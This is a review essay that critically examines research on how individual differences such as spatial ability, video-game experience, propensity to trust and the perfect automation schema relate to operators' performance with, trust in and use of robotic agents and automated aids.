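Wright and colleagues show the group averages only in a graph, but we can estimate the size of the high scorers' drop from the published figures. The overall average fell by 1.8 percentage points between the middle and highest levels. Because each group had 15 people, the high scorers must have lost 3.6 points more than the low scorers gained, which is about one target in a mission with 30. Wright and colleagues do not report a separate test of the drop. Their significant result covers all three levels together, so it could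 reflect the high scorers' large improvement when they first got help as much as their later decline.

The pattern for situation awareness was different. Without help, low scorers answered 57.4% of the questions correctly and high scorers 84.0%. With RoboLeader, the low scorers rose almost to the high scorers' level, while the high scorers did not benefit. The interaction was again significant (p = .028), but there was no special penalty at the highest level. Part of the gap without help may have arisen because the orientation test and the situation awareness questions were similar. The test asks people to work out compass directions from an aircraft's heading on a map, and the questions asked them to mark places on a map and, in two cases, to give their vehicle's compass direction.

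Wright and colleagues also gave the cube comparison test, but its scores were unrelated to either outcome (p = .88 for targets and .67 for situation awareness). Only the orientation test might matter here because a commander has to match a camera's view to the map but never has to rotate a cube. Chien and colleagues chose a test of imagined viewpoints for a similar reason. But two tests and two outcomes give four chances of a positive result, and neither of the orientation test's p-values (.030 and .028) would meet the strict threshold of .0125 for four tests.

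### Did the able operators switch off?

Wright and colleagues suggest that the highest level of help left skilled operators disengaged and possibly complacent. Complacency is hard to establish here because their paper describes no deliberate mistakes in RoboLeader's routes that operators could have failed to catch. The high scorers did worse at finding targets, a task they always did themselves. They may have been bored with the whole mission, but that would be a different problem from trusting the agent too much.

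Eye-tracking data provide a partial check on this explanation. If high scorers had stopped paying attention at the highest level of help, their eyes might have moved around the screen less. But spatial ability had no significant effect on how many times people's eyes came to rest, or for how long on average, at any level of help. These measures don't support disengagement, but it remains possible because people can look at a screen without taking much in.

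The recordings give some support to the idea that people with high spatial ability scan faster. High scorers on the orientation test looked at the ground robot's camera more often, while low scorers took longer looks at three of the four side views from their own vehicle. However, how people looked at their own vehicle's cameras did not predict how many targets they found. The scanning hypothesis therefore has a gap between scanning and finding targets, even before considering whether faster scanning helps people check the agent's advice.

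Wright and colleagues also split the sample by perceived attentional control, and they report in their abstract that only people with high scores benefited from increasing autonomy. The evidence is mainly pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort. The high scorers' pupils narrowed as RoboLeader did more, while the low scorers' stayed the same. Wright and colleagues took this to mean that the low scorers were working at full capacity regardless of how much help they had.

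But the difference in pattern was not significant (p = .106). The two groups also did not differ significantly in their workload ratings or in how much relief they reported from RoboLeader's help. Low scorers' eyes came to rest more often at every level, but this difference just missed significance (p = .065). The experiment with 64 students had the opposite result. Students with low perceived attentional control noticed more threats when the robot drove itself, while those with high scores noticed more when they steered it. The claim that only people with good attentional control benefit from autonomy therefore has little support.

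### What the trust survey measured

After the last mission, participants filled in a survey about RoboLeader at its highest level of help. Wright and colleagues found no correlation between the survey's total score and spatial ability or any other individual difference they had measured. The total score also did not correlate with the number of targets found, false alarms or workload.

The survey could easily have missed a difference in trust. Only 12 of its 22 items came from the trust questionnaire. The other ten covered things like whether the display was confusing and whether threats stayed on the screen long enough to be detected. Two of those ten were about use, asking whether people had used RoboLeader's recommendations and whether they had relied on it heavily. Adding all 22 items together makes it impossible to tell whether an operator with high spatial ability trusted the agent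 less, used it less or just found the screen easier to read.

The scores also varied little, which makes any correlation harder to find. The possible range was 22 to 154, but the lowest score was 108, an average of 4.9 out of 7 per item, so everyone was fairly satisfied. With 30 people, a correlation had to reach about .36 to be significant. People completed the survey only once, so it could not show whether their trust changed as RoboLeader took on more of the work.

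One participant wrote on the survey that RoboLeader might make poor terrain choices, but "I personally never had to reroute it". Wright and colleagues do not report how often people accepted, checked or changed its routes, so their experiment cannot show whether high scorers used its advice differently. The first of Chen and Terrence's aids was always right, so the students had no bad advice to catch. Neither experiment could therefore show whether spatial ability makes people less dependent on a machine, and neither found that it makes them less trusting.

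The evidence about performance is better. In most of these experiments, people with higher spatial ability performed better. In Chen and colleagues' first RoboLeader study, for example, they found more targets. Reliable help with one part of the job also seems to let people with low spatial ability catch up on another. The decline that Wright and colleagues found among high scorers given the most help is much less certain, because it was only about one target per mission and appeared with only one of two spatial tests. In *One size fits one*, a presentation from Australia's defence science organisation, Greenwell Barnden (2019) notes that few studies have related cognitive abilities to the benefits of automation and that their results are sometimes inconsistent. If an army gave operators with high spatial ability less help because of Wright and colleagues' result, those operators would lose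 a clear reduction in workload, even though the decline in performance may not be real.

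## Do people who play video games work differently with robots?

People who play a lot of video games tend to have higher spatial ability, so when an experiment finds that gamers supervise robots better, the cause may be their spatial ability. Gamers may perform better with robots, use a machine's advice differently, or trust the machine more or less than other people do. These are separate claims, and most of the evidence concerns performance.

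### Chasing a truck

In one RoboLeader experiment, Chen and Barnes recruited 28 people from the Orlando area, mostly students, none with military experience. Twenty were frequent gamers, who played daily or weekly, and eight played less often. Each participant directed four ground robots through a simulated town in pursuit of a truck moving at about 3 miles per hour. A drone relayed the truck's position to the map. Participants had 20 minutes to enclose the truck by blocking its road with at least two robots. They also watched video from all four robots and marked any insurgents.

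Each participant did this four times, with a different level of help each time. At the first level, participants had no help and placed every point on each robot's route by hand. At the second, they chose only the destinations and RoboLeader filled in the routes. The third level added bar charts showing how well the robots were closing in. At the highest level, RoboLeader also proposed the destinations, and participants could accept, change or reject each plan.

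| Average for all participants | No help | Routes | Routes and charts | Destinations, routes and charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosed the truck | 63% | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Minutes taken (20 if never enclosed) | 14.2 | 8.9 | 10.7 | 9.7 |
| Insurgents found | 46% | 45% | 48% | 44% |
| Situation awareness questions correct | 76% | 69% | 70% | 72% |

Participants enclosed the truck 89% of the time on average with RoboLeader's help, compared with 63% by hand. Without help, 70% of the frequent gamers succeeded, compared with 43% of the others. In a 2011 report on the experiment, Chen and colleagues called this difference significant, but they list the sample size for the test as seven. The percentages correspond to 14 of 20 frequent gamers and 3 of 7 others, with one person missing. Comparing those two groups directly gives a chi-squared value of about 1.6, below the 3.84 required for significance.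 Two more successes among the infrequent gamers would have closed the gap. The later journal article, reprinted by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, gives the percentages without the test.

Neither version reports how gamers and other participants compared when RoboLeader helped. But only one participant failed when RoboLeader filled in the routes, so there can have been almost no gap between the two groups.

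The frequent gamers also had better situation awareness, giving more correct answers to questions such as which route had the most insurgents. This result barely reached significance, with an F of 3.48 against a required 3.40. But Chen and Barnes had found the same advantage in their earlier RoboLeader work, which makes it more believable than the difference in catching the truck.

*Participant Game Play Experience Predicts Mental Model Formation, Task Performance, and Teaming* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2023) provides more recent evidence on performance. It analyzes a simulated rescue mission in *Minecraft*, a video game in which players move around a world made of blocks. Teams of three searched a collapsed building, and each member could clear debris, carry victims or treat them. Most of the 174 participants were male, and their average age was about 22. The paper does not give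 their occupations.

Among the 90 people who carried victims, those with more gaming experience moved more victims and worked more efficiently. Gaming experience explained between 6% and 8% of the differences between people on these measures (a correlation of roughly .25 to .28). That is a modest advantage, considering that the task took place inside a video game. Bendell and colleagues report results for only this role, and they did not analyze trust in a machine or use of its advice.

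In a separate online study, undergraduates sorted 29 cards naming parts of the rescue task into groups. Experienced gamers' groupings were more similar to one another's than other students' were, which suggests that the gamers understood the task more similarly. However, the reported F statistic of 105 exaggerates the certainty of this result because the analysis treated 541 pairs of students as independent observations, when there were only 47 students.

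### Does gaming help because it improves spatial ability?

In 2008, Schuster, Fincannon and colleagues tested this explanation in *The Role of Spatial Ability in the Relationship Between Video Game Experience*. They had 120 students from the University of Central Florida work in pairs on a reconnaissance mission in a scale model of a town. One student planned routes for a ground robot and the other for a drone. Assistants played the part of the vehicles' software and followed the routes. Three raters counted how many objectives the correct vehicle had reached. The students also took a spatial test and rated their familiarity with video games from 1 to 6.

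| Correlation | 60 ground robot operators | 60 drone operators |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming and spatial ability | .45 | .38 |
| Gaming and route success | .42 | .19 |
| Spatial ability and route success | .55 | .17 |

Schuster and colleagues asked whether spatial ability was a mediator, meaning that gaming improves spatial ability, which in turn improves route planning. If so, gamers should plan better routes and have higher spatial ability. Gaming should also make less difference to route planning among people with the same spatial ability.

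The data from the ground robot operators met all three conditions. To check the last one, Schuster and colleagues put gaming and spatial ability into the same regression, which estimates how strongly each is related to route success when the other is held constant. The figure for gaming fell from .42 to .21 and was no longer significant, while the figure for spatial ability was .46. A drop of .21 is what we would expect if gaming improves route success through spatial ability, because multiplying the link from gaming to spatial ability (.45) by the link from spatial ability to route success (.46) gives .21. If so, about half of the gamers' advantage comes through spatial ability.

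But people who are good at picturing space may simply enjoy games more and so play more, even if playing does nothing for their spatial ability. They would also plan better routes, which would produce the same three correlations and therefore the same fall from .42 to .21. The regression cannot show which explanation is right because the researchers measured gaming and spatial ability at the same time. Something else, such as long practice with computers, could also have raised both.

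An experiment could test whether games improve spatial ability and route planning by randomly assigning people to play games or do something else, then measuring both skills. Schuster and colleagues recommend such a study and cite earlier experiments in which beginners' spatial scores rose after they played. Even random assignment would leave some doubt about whether better spatial ability leads to better route planning, because games might improve the two separately.

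Neither gaming nor spatial ability predicted route success for the drone operators. Schuster and colleagues think this was because no-fly zones left few routes to choose from. By a rough test, the difference between the two roles is fairly convincing for spatial ability (.55 against .17) but could easily be due to chance for gaming (.42 against .19).

### Do gamers follow the machine more?

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, examined how operators work with software that plans for several unmanned vehicles at once. The software prompted operators to consider new plans at one of three rates. Very frequent replanning raised workload and worsened overall performance. Participants with gaming experience tended to collaborate more with the software, and Cummings and colleagues concluded that this led to better performance.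 Their abstract does not describe the participants or how they measured gaming experience.

This is evidence about use, but the causal claim has the same weakness as the mediation result, because nobody assigned the gamers to collaborate more. They may have performed better because they handled the controls faster, which would also have given them more time to consider the software's plans.

A later experiment in the same research group reached a less favorable conclusion about gamers. In *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013), 48 students and researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, five of them with military service, supervised four simulated vehicles searching for targets. Software scheduled the vehicles, and participants could add search tasks or ask for a new schedule. Before the missions, one third of the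 participants read a passage that encouraged trust in the scheduler, one third read a passage that discouraged it, and the rest read neither.

Clare concluded that frequent gamers were more likely to trust the scheduler too much. Gamers encouraged to trust it less performed 10% better than those encouraged to trust it more. An operator who always followed the scheduler would have searched 56.2% of the area, whereas the participants averaged 63.0%. These results could reconcile the two studies, since working closely with software helps when its plans are good and hurts when the operator could improve on them.

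The 10% figure is weaker evidence of overtrust than it looks. It compares gamers who read the encouraging passage with gamers who read the discouraging one. The encouraging passage may have made gamers perform worse, so the figure does not show that they trust the scheduler too much without prompting. Across all 48 people, the passages made no significant difference to the area searched. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, the effect on performance appeared when the researchers looked at regular or experienced gamers separately. Only 16 people read each passage, including non-gamers, so that comparison involved few participants. Lower trust may also have led to mistaken attacks. Operators attacked a target by mistake in 14 missions, 11 of them run by people who had read the discouraging passage.

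Across the whole sample, frequent gamers spent less of the mission busy with the controls, and the relation was fairly strong (−.45). Clare suggests that they clicked through the same tasks faster. But busy time included asking for new schedules and adding search tasks, so gamers might also have been less busy because they intervened less. Gaming did not significantly predict how much area people searched or how many targets they found.

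The truck experiment recorded use more directly, through button presses. At RoboLeader's highest level of help, participants changed or rejected 47% of its plans, perhaps because of flaws in how it planned. People with higher spatial ability changed or rejected 54%, compared with 41% for people with lower spatial ability. This fits the idea that operators who can check plans quickly check more of them, although changing more plans was not related to better performance. People with low perceived attentional control did not accept more plans than others, which counts against the idea that they depend more on the help they have. Chen and Barnes report no comparison between gamers and others on this measure, so we can't tell from this experiment whether gamers accept a robot agent's advice more readily.

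### Do gamers trust the machine more?

Clare's participants filled in the standard 12-item trust questionnaire at the end of the experiment, and gaming did not significantly predict their scores. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that gamers generally overtrust. Gamers might have started with more trust and lost it as they worked with the scheduler, but a single questionnaire could not detect that change.

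A much larger *Minecraft* experiment provides some evidence in the other direction. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) covers 1,095 simulated bomb disposal missions by 276 people, mostly young men who took part online. They worked in teams of three with a real AI adviser, which sent text messages about teamwork, such as how to share out the work. The researchers classified teams as high or low in "taskwork potential", which combined gaming experience with a questionnaire on sense of direction. Teams with high taskwork potential tended to rate the adviser as more trustworthy, and their mission scores did not explain the difference.

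The measure combined gaming with sense of direction, so the result may be due mostly to sense of direction. The sample is also less informative than 1,095 missions suggests, because the analysis counted each mission separately even though the same people could return. One person returned 131 times. Taskwork potential accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the four ratings of the adviser taken together.

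It is also unclear whether the higher ratings were a mistake. The advisers' lack of a clear overall benefit would suggest overtrust, but teams with high potential for both taskwork and teamwork seemed to gain more from the advice about sharing work, so they may have had better reason to trust it.

### What does "plays weekly" measure?

The studies measured gaming in different ways. ARL asked how often people play, Schuster and colleagues asked how familiar they were with games, and Bendell and colleagues combined 15 questions about years and frequency of play, some of them about *Minecraft*. Bendell and colleagues note that the field has no standard measure. ARL's question lumps all kinds of games together and does not measure skill or past experience, so someone who played strategy games for ten years and then stopped does not count as a frequent gamer.

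Frequent gamers may also differ from other people in age and sex. The truck experiment had 25 men and three women, so it was nearly impossible to separate the effect of gaming from any difference between men and women. Recruitment can make such problems worse. Bendell and colleagues advertised their online study as surveys to help develop better AI, and 48% of the participants were men. The rescue missions were advertised as a chance to play *Minecraft* for money, and those participants were 74% men and had more gaming experience on average. People with little gaming experience were also more likely to leave the card-sorting task unfinished, which removed them from that analysis.

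The hardest problem is that the simulators resemble games. In the truck experiment, people with about an hour of training directed vehicles by clicking on a map while watching several moving pictures, much as players do in many strategy games. Frequent gamers may have done better simply because the controls were familiar, and that advantage might disappear after a week of practice. Familiarity would also explain why gamers reported less effort in *Strategic Advantage in the sky. Gaming Expertise and Operational Efficiency*, a study of gamers as drone pilots by Ramallo-Luna, González-Torre and colleagues.

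If gamers do better because they are already familiar with the controls, their advantage should shrink as everyone gets used to the controls. Chen and Barnes could check this in their existing data. They varied the order of their four scenarios, so they could compare the gap between gamers and others in the first 20 minutes with the gap in the last 20.

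## Does a general tendency to trust machines predict trust in a particular robot?

Some people are more inclined than others to trust a machine they know nothing about. This propensity to trust helps predict what people say about a machine they have just encountered. It is much less useful for predicting what they will think after using the machine for a while, and the evidence that it predicts how they use the machine is weak.

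### Before and after the first meeting

Dispositional trust is the trust a person has in a machine before using it, and history-based trust is the trust they build through use. Merritt and Ilgen (2008), in *Not all trust is created equal*, separated the two in an experiment with 255 students, who searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons and could get help from an automatic screener. Some students had a better screener than others. All answered the same six questions about trust before and after using it.

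The two sets of answers measured different things. Before the task, students could base their trust on little except their general attitude to machines. Afterwards that attitude mattered less, and their trust depended more on how good they thought the screener was. These opinions accounted for 52% of the variation in trust beyond what the screener's actual characteristics explained. The figure probably overstates their influence, because students judged the screener and rated their trust in it at about the same time, and judging whether a screener is dependable is close to saying whether you trust it. But students whose screeners were equally good still formed different opinions of them, and those differences were related to personality. Propensity may therefore still influence trust after the first meeting by affecting how people judge what they see.

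A simple calculation shows why a first impression should fade. Suppose a robot's suggestions are right 70% of the time, but a trusting operator initially expects 90% and a wary one expects 50%. Both give that initial expectation as much weight as ten suggestions they have seen.

| Suggestions seen | Trusting operator expects | Wary operator expects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
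| 10 (7 right) | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 90 (63 right) | 72% | 68% | 4 points |

After 90 suggestions, the two trust the robot almost equally, although neither has changed in their general tendency to trust machines. An experimenter would therefore find that this tendency had a large effect on trust at the start and very little by the end.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reviews experiments in which trust rose after a machine's successes and fell after its failures, with failures having a much stronger effect. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a paper on automated driving, describes trust as vague and unstable at first and steadier with experience. One early failure could therefore lower trust more than the table suggests.

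People also differ in how much their trust changes. *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014) cites earlier studies in which a change in a machine's abilities altered some people's trust substantially and other people's only slightly. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) sorted people into three patterns of change and predicted each person's pattern from seven characteristics with 70% accuracy. How much better this is than guessing depends on how common each pattern is. If 60% of people followed one pattern, guessing that pattern for everyone would be right 60% of the time.

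The gap in the table also closes only if both operators keep using the agent. If the wary one gives up after ten suggestions, that operator will go on expecting 60% while the other settles near 72%. The same can happen to a whole unit. In a 2011 paper reprinted by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, Hancock, Billings and colleagues describe an armed robot that the Army sent to Iraq in 2007. Malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. Soldiers did not trust it to work safely, so they never used it in the field and could not learn whether it had become any safer.

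The same paper mentions military robots that nobody ever took out of the box, often because they had a bad reputation. A robot's reputation is different from a person's disposition to trust machines, though both affect trust before first use. *More Than a Feeling*, an article on trust in robots, distinguishes three layers: propensity to trust automation, initial learned trust and dynamic learned trust. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* explains initial learned trust as trust before interacting with a system, and dynamic learned trust as trust formed during the interaction. A trust rating taken just before the first mission therefore reflects both the operator's propensity and whatever they have already heard about the robot.

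### Does the robot matter more than the person?

The 2011 paper by Hancock and colleagues, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, is the usual source for the claim that people's characteristics matter little. A meta-analysis pools the results of earlier studies. They found 29 relevant works published between 1996 and 2010, of which 10 reported usable correlations with trust and 11 reported usable comparisons between groups. For the comparisons, the table gives *d*, the difference between two groups' average trust measured in standard deviations.

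| What might affect trust | Average correlation | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | .24 (8 studies) | .67 (8 studies) |
| The person | .09 (7 studies) | −.02 (2 studies) |
| The environment, including team and task | .11 (4 studies) | .47 (5 studies) |

On both measures, trust was most strongly related to characteristics of the robot and least related to those of the person. Among the correlations, the robot's performance, such as its reliability, correlated with trust at .34. Features such as its personality or how close it stood had almost no relation to trust (.03).

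The figures for people are much less reliable. Only two experiments contributed to the *d* of −.02, and their separate results were +.01 and −.88. Their simple average is −.44. An average of −.02 would require giving the first experiment about 97% of the weight, so either the weighting was very unusual or one of the published numbers is wrong.

The correlation of .09 is an average of very different results. By the paper's estimate, chance accounts for only about a tenth of the variation among the correlations for people. The remaining variation suggests that a typical result lay about .36 above or below the average. The category combined abilities and personal characteristics, which need not all affect trust in the same direction. Expertise might lower trust in a poor robot while a trusting nature raised it, and the average would then be close to zero even if both effects were large.

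Allowing for that spread also weakens the ranking. A rough calculation from the published variances gives a range for the average correlation with trust of −.19 to .37 for the person's characteristics and −.08 to .56 for the robot's. These ranges overlap too much to tell from the correlations alone which matters more. The experiments are stronger evidence that the robot matters, since eight of them produced a large average effect. But the size of that effect depends partly on how unreliable the experimenters made their robots, and they cannot assign people personalities in the same way. A robot that fails half the time will affect trust more than one that fails a tenth of the time.

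Hancock and colleagues warned against concluding that human characteristics are unimportant, and they listed propensity to trust among the topics with too few studies. They also noted that researchers had nearly always measured trust with a single questionnaire, given after people had interacted with the robot. One would expect propensity to matter least at that point.

Later meta-analyses gave people's characteristics more importance. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) widened the scope from robots to all automation. It drew 164 effect sizes from 30 studies that compared groups and 63 from 16 studies that reported correlations. Hancock and colleagues then updated their analysis of robots in *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), which found factors in all three categories (human, robot and context) that significantly influenced trust.

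*Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, a paper on robots in physical therapy, reports that the update still ranked robot factors above human factors, and gives satisfaction with a robot interaction as an example of a human factor that proved significant. The person feels that satisfaction, but it comes from using the robot and can't be measured before they first meet. A larger role for human factors therefore doesn't necessarily mean a larger role for the general tendency to trust machines.

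### Choosing a route for a convoy

*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) reports a military-themed test in which people received conflicting advice from two sources. The 126 participants, who took part online, were undergraduates in an introductory political science course at North Carolina State University, with an average age of 19. Each had to choose the safest of three routes for a convoy through a hostile city. A map marked past roadside bombs and areas of insurgent activity, making one route visibly the safest. In a 30-second video, a human intelligence officer recommended a different route based on separate information. Neither source favored the third route.

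Before the task, the students answered ten questions about how trusting they were in general. Afterwards they rated the workload, the risk, and their trust in the map and in the officer. Pearson and colleagues used regressions to predict trust in each adviser from general trust, workload and risk. A coefficient of 1 would mean that trust rose by one standard deviation for each standard deviation increase in the predictor.

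| Predictor | Trust in the map | Trust in the officer |
|---|---|---|
| General trust | .33 | .50 |
| Perceived workload | −.25 | not significant |
| Perceived risk | not significant | .23 |

More trusting students trusted both advisers more. Both results were highly significant, and with 126 participants they are less likely than most results in this field to be due to chance in a small sample. Together, the three predictors explained 33% of the variation in trust in the officer. Pearson and colleagues report 23% for trust in the map, but their F value of 8.19 implies about 17%.

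The stronger link to trust in the officer makes sense because the questionnaire was largely about people and included the statement "I believe in human goodness". It also predicted trust in a map, which suggests that a general readiness to trust extends to machines. This result may also reflect a habit of agreeing with positive statements, since students with that habit would score high on all three questionnaires.

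Propensity was also likely to matter in this experiment because the students had no history with either adviser. They met each one once and never found out which route was safe, which is the situation in the first row of the earlier table. The result doesn't show how much propensity would affect a convoy commander's trust in a map after a month of using it.

We also cannot tell from the students' general trust which route they took. Pearson and colleagues reported no analysis of the choices, and the trust ratings are not enough to infer them. More trusting students trusted both the map and the officer more, but the two gave incompatible advice. Predicting a student's choice would require knowing which of the two the student trusted more, and general trust raises trust in both. According to Pearson and colleagues, the 40 participants in an earlier study by Lyons and Stokes depended more on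 automation when the risk was higher, but that study did not measure trust.

### Attitudes to a talking robot

Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested whether attitudes to robots predict trust after a real conversation with one. The 29 participants came from the Laurentian University community in Canada, and many were students. Each spent about 25 minutes alone with a small mobile robot, playing an investigator looking for a missing laboratory robot.

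In the first task, participants had five minutes to find the culprit among 24 suspects by asking the robot yes-or-no questions. In the second, they had ten minutes to work out the missing robot's location from technical logs, and could ask for help. The robot offered some participants encouragement and advice without being asked, while for the others it mostly answered questions. Participants filled in a questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots beforehand and two trust questionnaires at the end.

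Prior attitudes did not correlate significantly with trust after the interaction. Heron and Lau took this to suggest that the conversation shaped trust more than people's dispositions did. But the largest correlation they report between trust and either of the two traits they measured was −.33, about as strong as the link between general trust and the map in the convoy study. Their study was too small to establish a correlation of that size. Heron and Lau say the correlations cover all 29 people, but the published p-values fit a sample of 24, the number left after they set aside five sessions in which the robot's speech recognition had mostly failed. A study with 24 people would miss a true correlation of .33 about two times in three.

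The main analysis of the same 24 sessions did find a relation. After adjusting for which version of the robot people had met and whether they were native English speakers, it found that those with more negative attitudes reported significantly lower trust on one of the two questionnaires (p = .016). The estimated difference was 7.4 points on a 100-point scale, apparently for each standard deviation of attitude. If so, people one standard deviation above and below average would differ by about 15 points, close to the 16-point difference associated with the robot's more helpful manner. A second statistical method linked negative attitudes to lower trust on both questionnaires.

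The study is therefore poor evidence that prior attitudes stop mattering once people have met a robot. It is a pilot with uncertain estimates, and disliking robots is not quite the same as being slow to trust them. But its results fit a moderate effect better than no effect.

Heron and Lau also measured how much people enjoy effortful thinking. This trait was not significantly related to trust, but people who scored high on it reasoned aloud with the robot more (r = .57). A trait can therefore be related to how people work with a machine even when it is not significantly related to how much they say they trust it. Heron and Lau tested many correlations without correcting for multiple comparisons, so this result needs to be replicated. The correlation also does not measure whether people used the robot's advice. In the first task, the robot was the only source of information, so even the wariest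 participant had to ask it.

### What people say and what they do

In *Can I Get a Second Opinion?*, Hass (2019) had people judge medical images with an automated aid. She measured many of their characteristics, including personality, risk-taking and desire for control. These predicted people's attitudes of trust but did not significantly predict whether they used the aid. Her abstract does not describe the participants.

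The contrast is partly due to what she counted as an attitude. One of her outcomes was propensity to trust, and another was complacency potential, which covers attitudes that may lead people to stop checking a machine. Both were measured with questionnaires about machines in general, not the aid in the experiment. Predicting these scores from a personality questionnaire therefore reveals little about trust in a particular machine, and it is not surprising that use was harder to predict.

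In *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, Drzakowski (2005) distinguished the decision to use a machine from the decision to check it for errors. In her experiment, 253 undergraduates looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage and could consult an automatic screener. Students' trust in the screener and how much they liked it affected both decisions, but the broader traits of extraversion, conscientiousness and belief in one's own ability had no significant effect on either.

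Merritt and Ilgen were more positive about traits, concluding that extraversion and propensity to trust machines can improve predictions of use. Their task and number of students are so close to Drzakowski's that both works may describe the same experiment, so it is safer not to count them as separate evidence. The conclusions may differ because the analyses did. Drzakowski looked for a simple correlation between extraversion and use, while Merritt and Ilgen looked for effects that depended on how good the machine was. If trusting people use a good screener more than others do but abandon a bad one sooner, the two tendencies will cancel out in a simple correlation. A belief that machines ought to be perfect could produce that pattern.

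People can also ignore advice regardless of their general tendency to trust machines. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants in another X-ray task simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Many made little use of either. In the paper, "reliance" means any use of advice. When most people judge for themselves, differences in how much they trust the advisers have little chance to affect their decisions.

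Even if propensity does affect use, the effect is probably small. Suppose that it works only through trust in the particular machine, that propensity correlates .33 with trust, as in the convoy study, and that trust correlates .40 with use. The correlation between propensity and use would then be .33 × .40, or about .13. A researcher would need about 450 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. With 126 people, the chance would be about 30%. A non-significant result in a study of ordinary size is therefore consistent with either a small effect on use or no effect.

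A small effect on use can help performance in some cases and harm it in others. In the earlier example, four of an agent's six suggestions were right, so an operator who could not tell the good ones from the bad did better by accepting more of them. If only two are right, a trusting nature that raises the share accepted from 50% to 70% lowers that operator's average number of correct decisions from 3.0 to 2.6.

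## What happens when people expect automation to be perfect?

Someone who trusts machines readily may still give up on one after a single mistake. In 2002 Dzindolet and colleagues explained this with an organised set of beliefs they called the perfect automation schema. People know that other people make mistakes but expect machines to work almost perfectly. A machine's error therefore stands out, and trust in the machine falls sharply, to a lower level than trust in a person who made the same error.

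### Looking for soldiers in photographs

The idea grew out of experiments with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma, which Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) describe in the ARL report *A Framework of Automation Use*. Students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post, each for three-quarters of a second. About half contained one soldier, camouflaged to varying degrees. An automated aid labeled the soldier "present" or "absent". The experimenters told the students that the aid looked for contrasts suggesting a human being.

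In one experiment, students saw the aid's advice before they answered. The aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. On an error measure where 0 is perfect and .5 is guessing, students averaged .27 when the aid was wrong and .13 when it was right. This gap shows that the aid influenced the students. Dzindolet and colleagues took it as evidence that people overuse an aid, but it doesn't establish that, because even someone who gives the advice exactly the right weight will do worse when it is wrong.

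In other experiments, students gave their own answer before they saw the aid's. At the end, some learned how many errors they and the aid had made. Each student then chose whether their own answers or the aid's would earn them coupons on ten randomly picked photographs, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Of the students who learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers.

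This measures use directly, but the choice cost the students little. Someone who was right 80% of the time would expect to earn $4.00 from their own answers and $4.50 from an aid's answers if it was right 90% of the time. A student might give up 50 cents to be judged on their own work. When students in one of these experiments explained their choice, only 23% said they trusted the aid less than themselves.

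The group's 2003 paper, *The role of trust in automation reliance*, examined trust more closely in three studies with Cameron University students, using the same kind of photographs. ("Reliance" in the title means any use of an aid.) The students initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their use of it.

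An explanation of why the aid makes errors could help students make better decisions about when to rely on it. A student who knows that the aid looks for contrasts might guess that a shadow could cause an error, and so check its answers on shadowy photographs and accept the others. But the explanation might only reassure students by making errors seem normal, which would increase their use of a bad aid as easily as a good one. Higher trust and greater use could result from either effect, so they don't show which one occurred.

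A fall in trust also doesn't always change what people do. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days. Participants could run each part of the plant by hand or leave it to the automation, and one part failed from time to time. They rarely switched between manual and automatic control during a session, even after a failure.

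### Two operators see the same failure

The perfect automation schema has two parts. High expectations are the belief that machines are nearly always right, and all-or-none thinking is the belief that a machine either works or is broken. High expectations should raise trust before anything goes wrong. All-or-none thinking should matter once there is an error, because someone who thinks this way would take the error as a sign that the machine is broken.

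Suppose two operators expect a new robot agent's suggestions to be right 97% of the time, and its first suggestion is wrong. One operator thinks of reliability as a matter of degree and gives the initial expectation as much weight as ten observed suggestions, so this operator now expects the agent to be right 88% of the time.

The other operator thinks in all-or-none terms, believing that a working agent is right 99% of the time and a broken one only half the time. Before the mistake, this operator was 95% sure that the agent was working. Because a working agent would rarely make such a mistake, the operator now thinks there is a 72% chance that it is broken.

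| | Expected accuracy before | After one wrong suggestion | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks in degrees | 97% | 88% | 9 points |
| Thinks in all-or-none terms | 97% | 63% | 34 points |

Both operators have reasoned correctly from their beliefs. All-or-none thinking is the better way to judge some machines, such as a robot with a loose camera, but it works poorly for software that is usually right and tends to make errors in certain situations.

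In this example, the all-or-none operator's expectation climbs back to about 87% if the agent's next three suggestions are right. But an operator who believes the agent is broken has good reason to switch it off before then. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) mentions a pilot who said that if a system that stops aircraft from hitting the ground made one mistake, pilots would probably turn it off.

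A trust questionnaire at the end of a mission would not show how an operator's trust had changed. After the same wrong suggestion, an operator who thinks in degrees and expected only 70% from the start would be at 64%, almost the same as the all-or-none operator.

### Putting the belief into a questionnaire

For more than a decade, researchers had no questionnaire for the perfect automation schema, so they inferred the belief from the fall in trust that it was supposed to explain. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Huber, Lee and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first questionnaire, which later researchers usually credit to co-author Merritt. It measures high expectations with statements such as "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions," and all-or-none thinking with statements such as "If an automated system makes an error,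 then it is broken."

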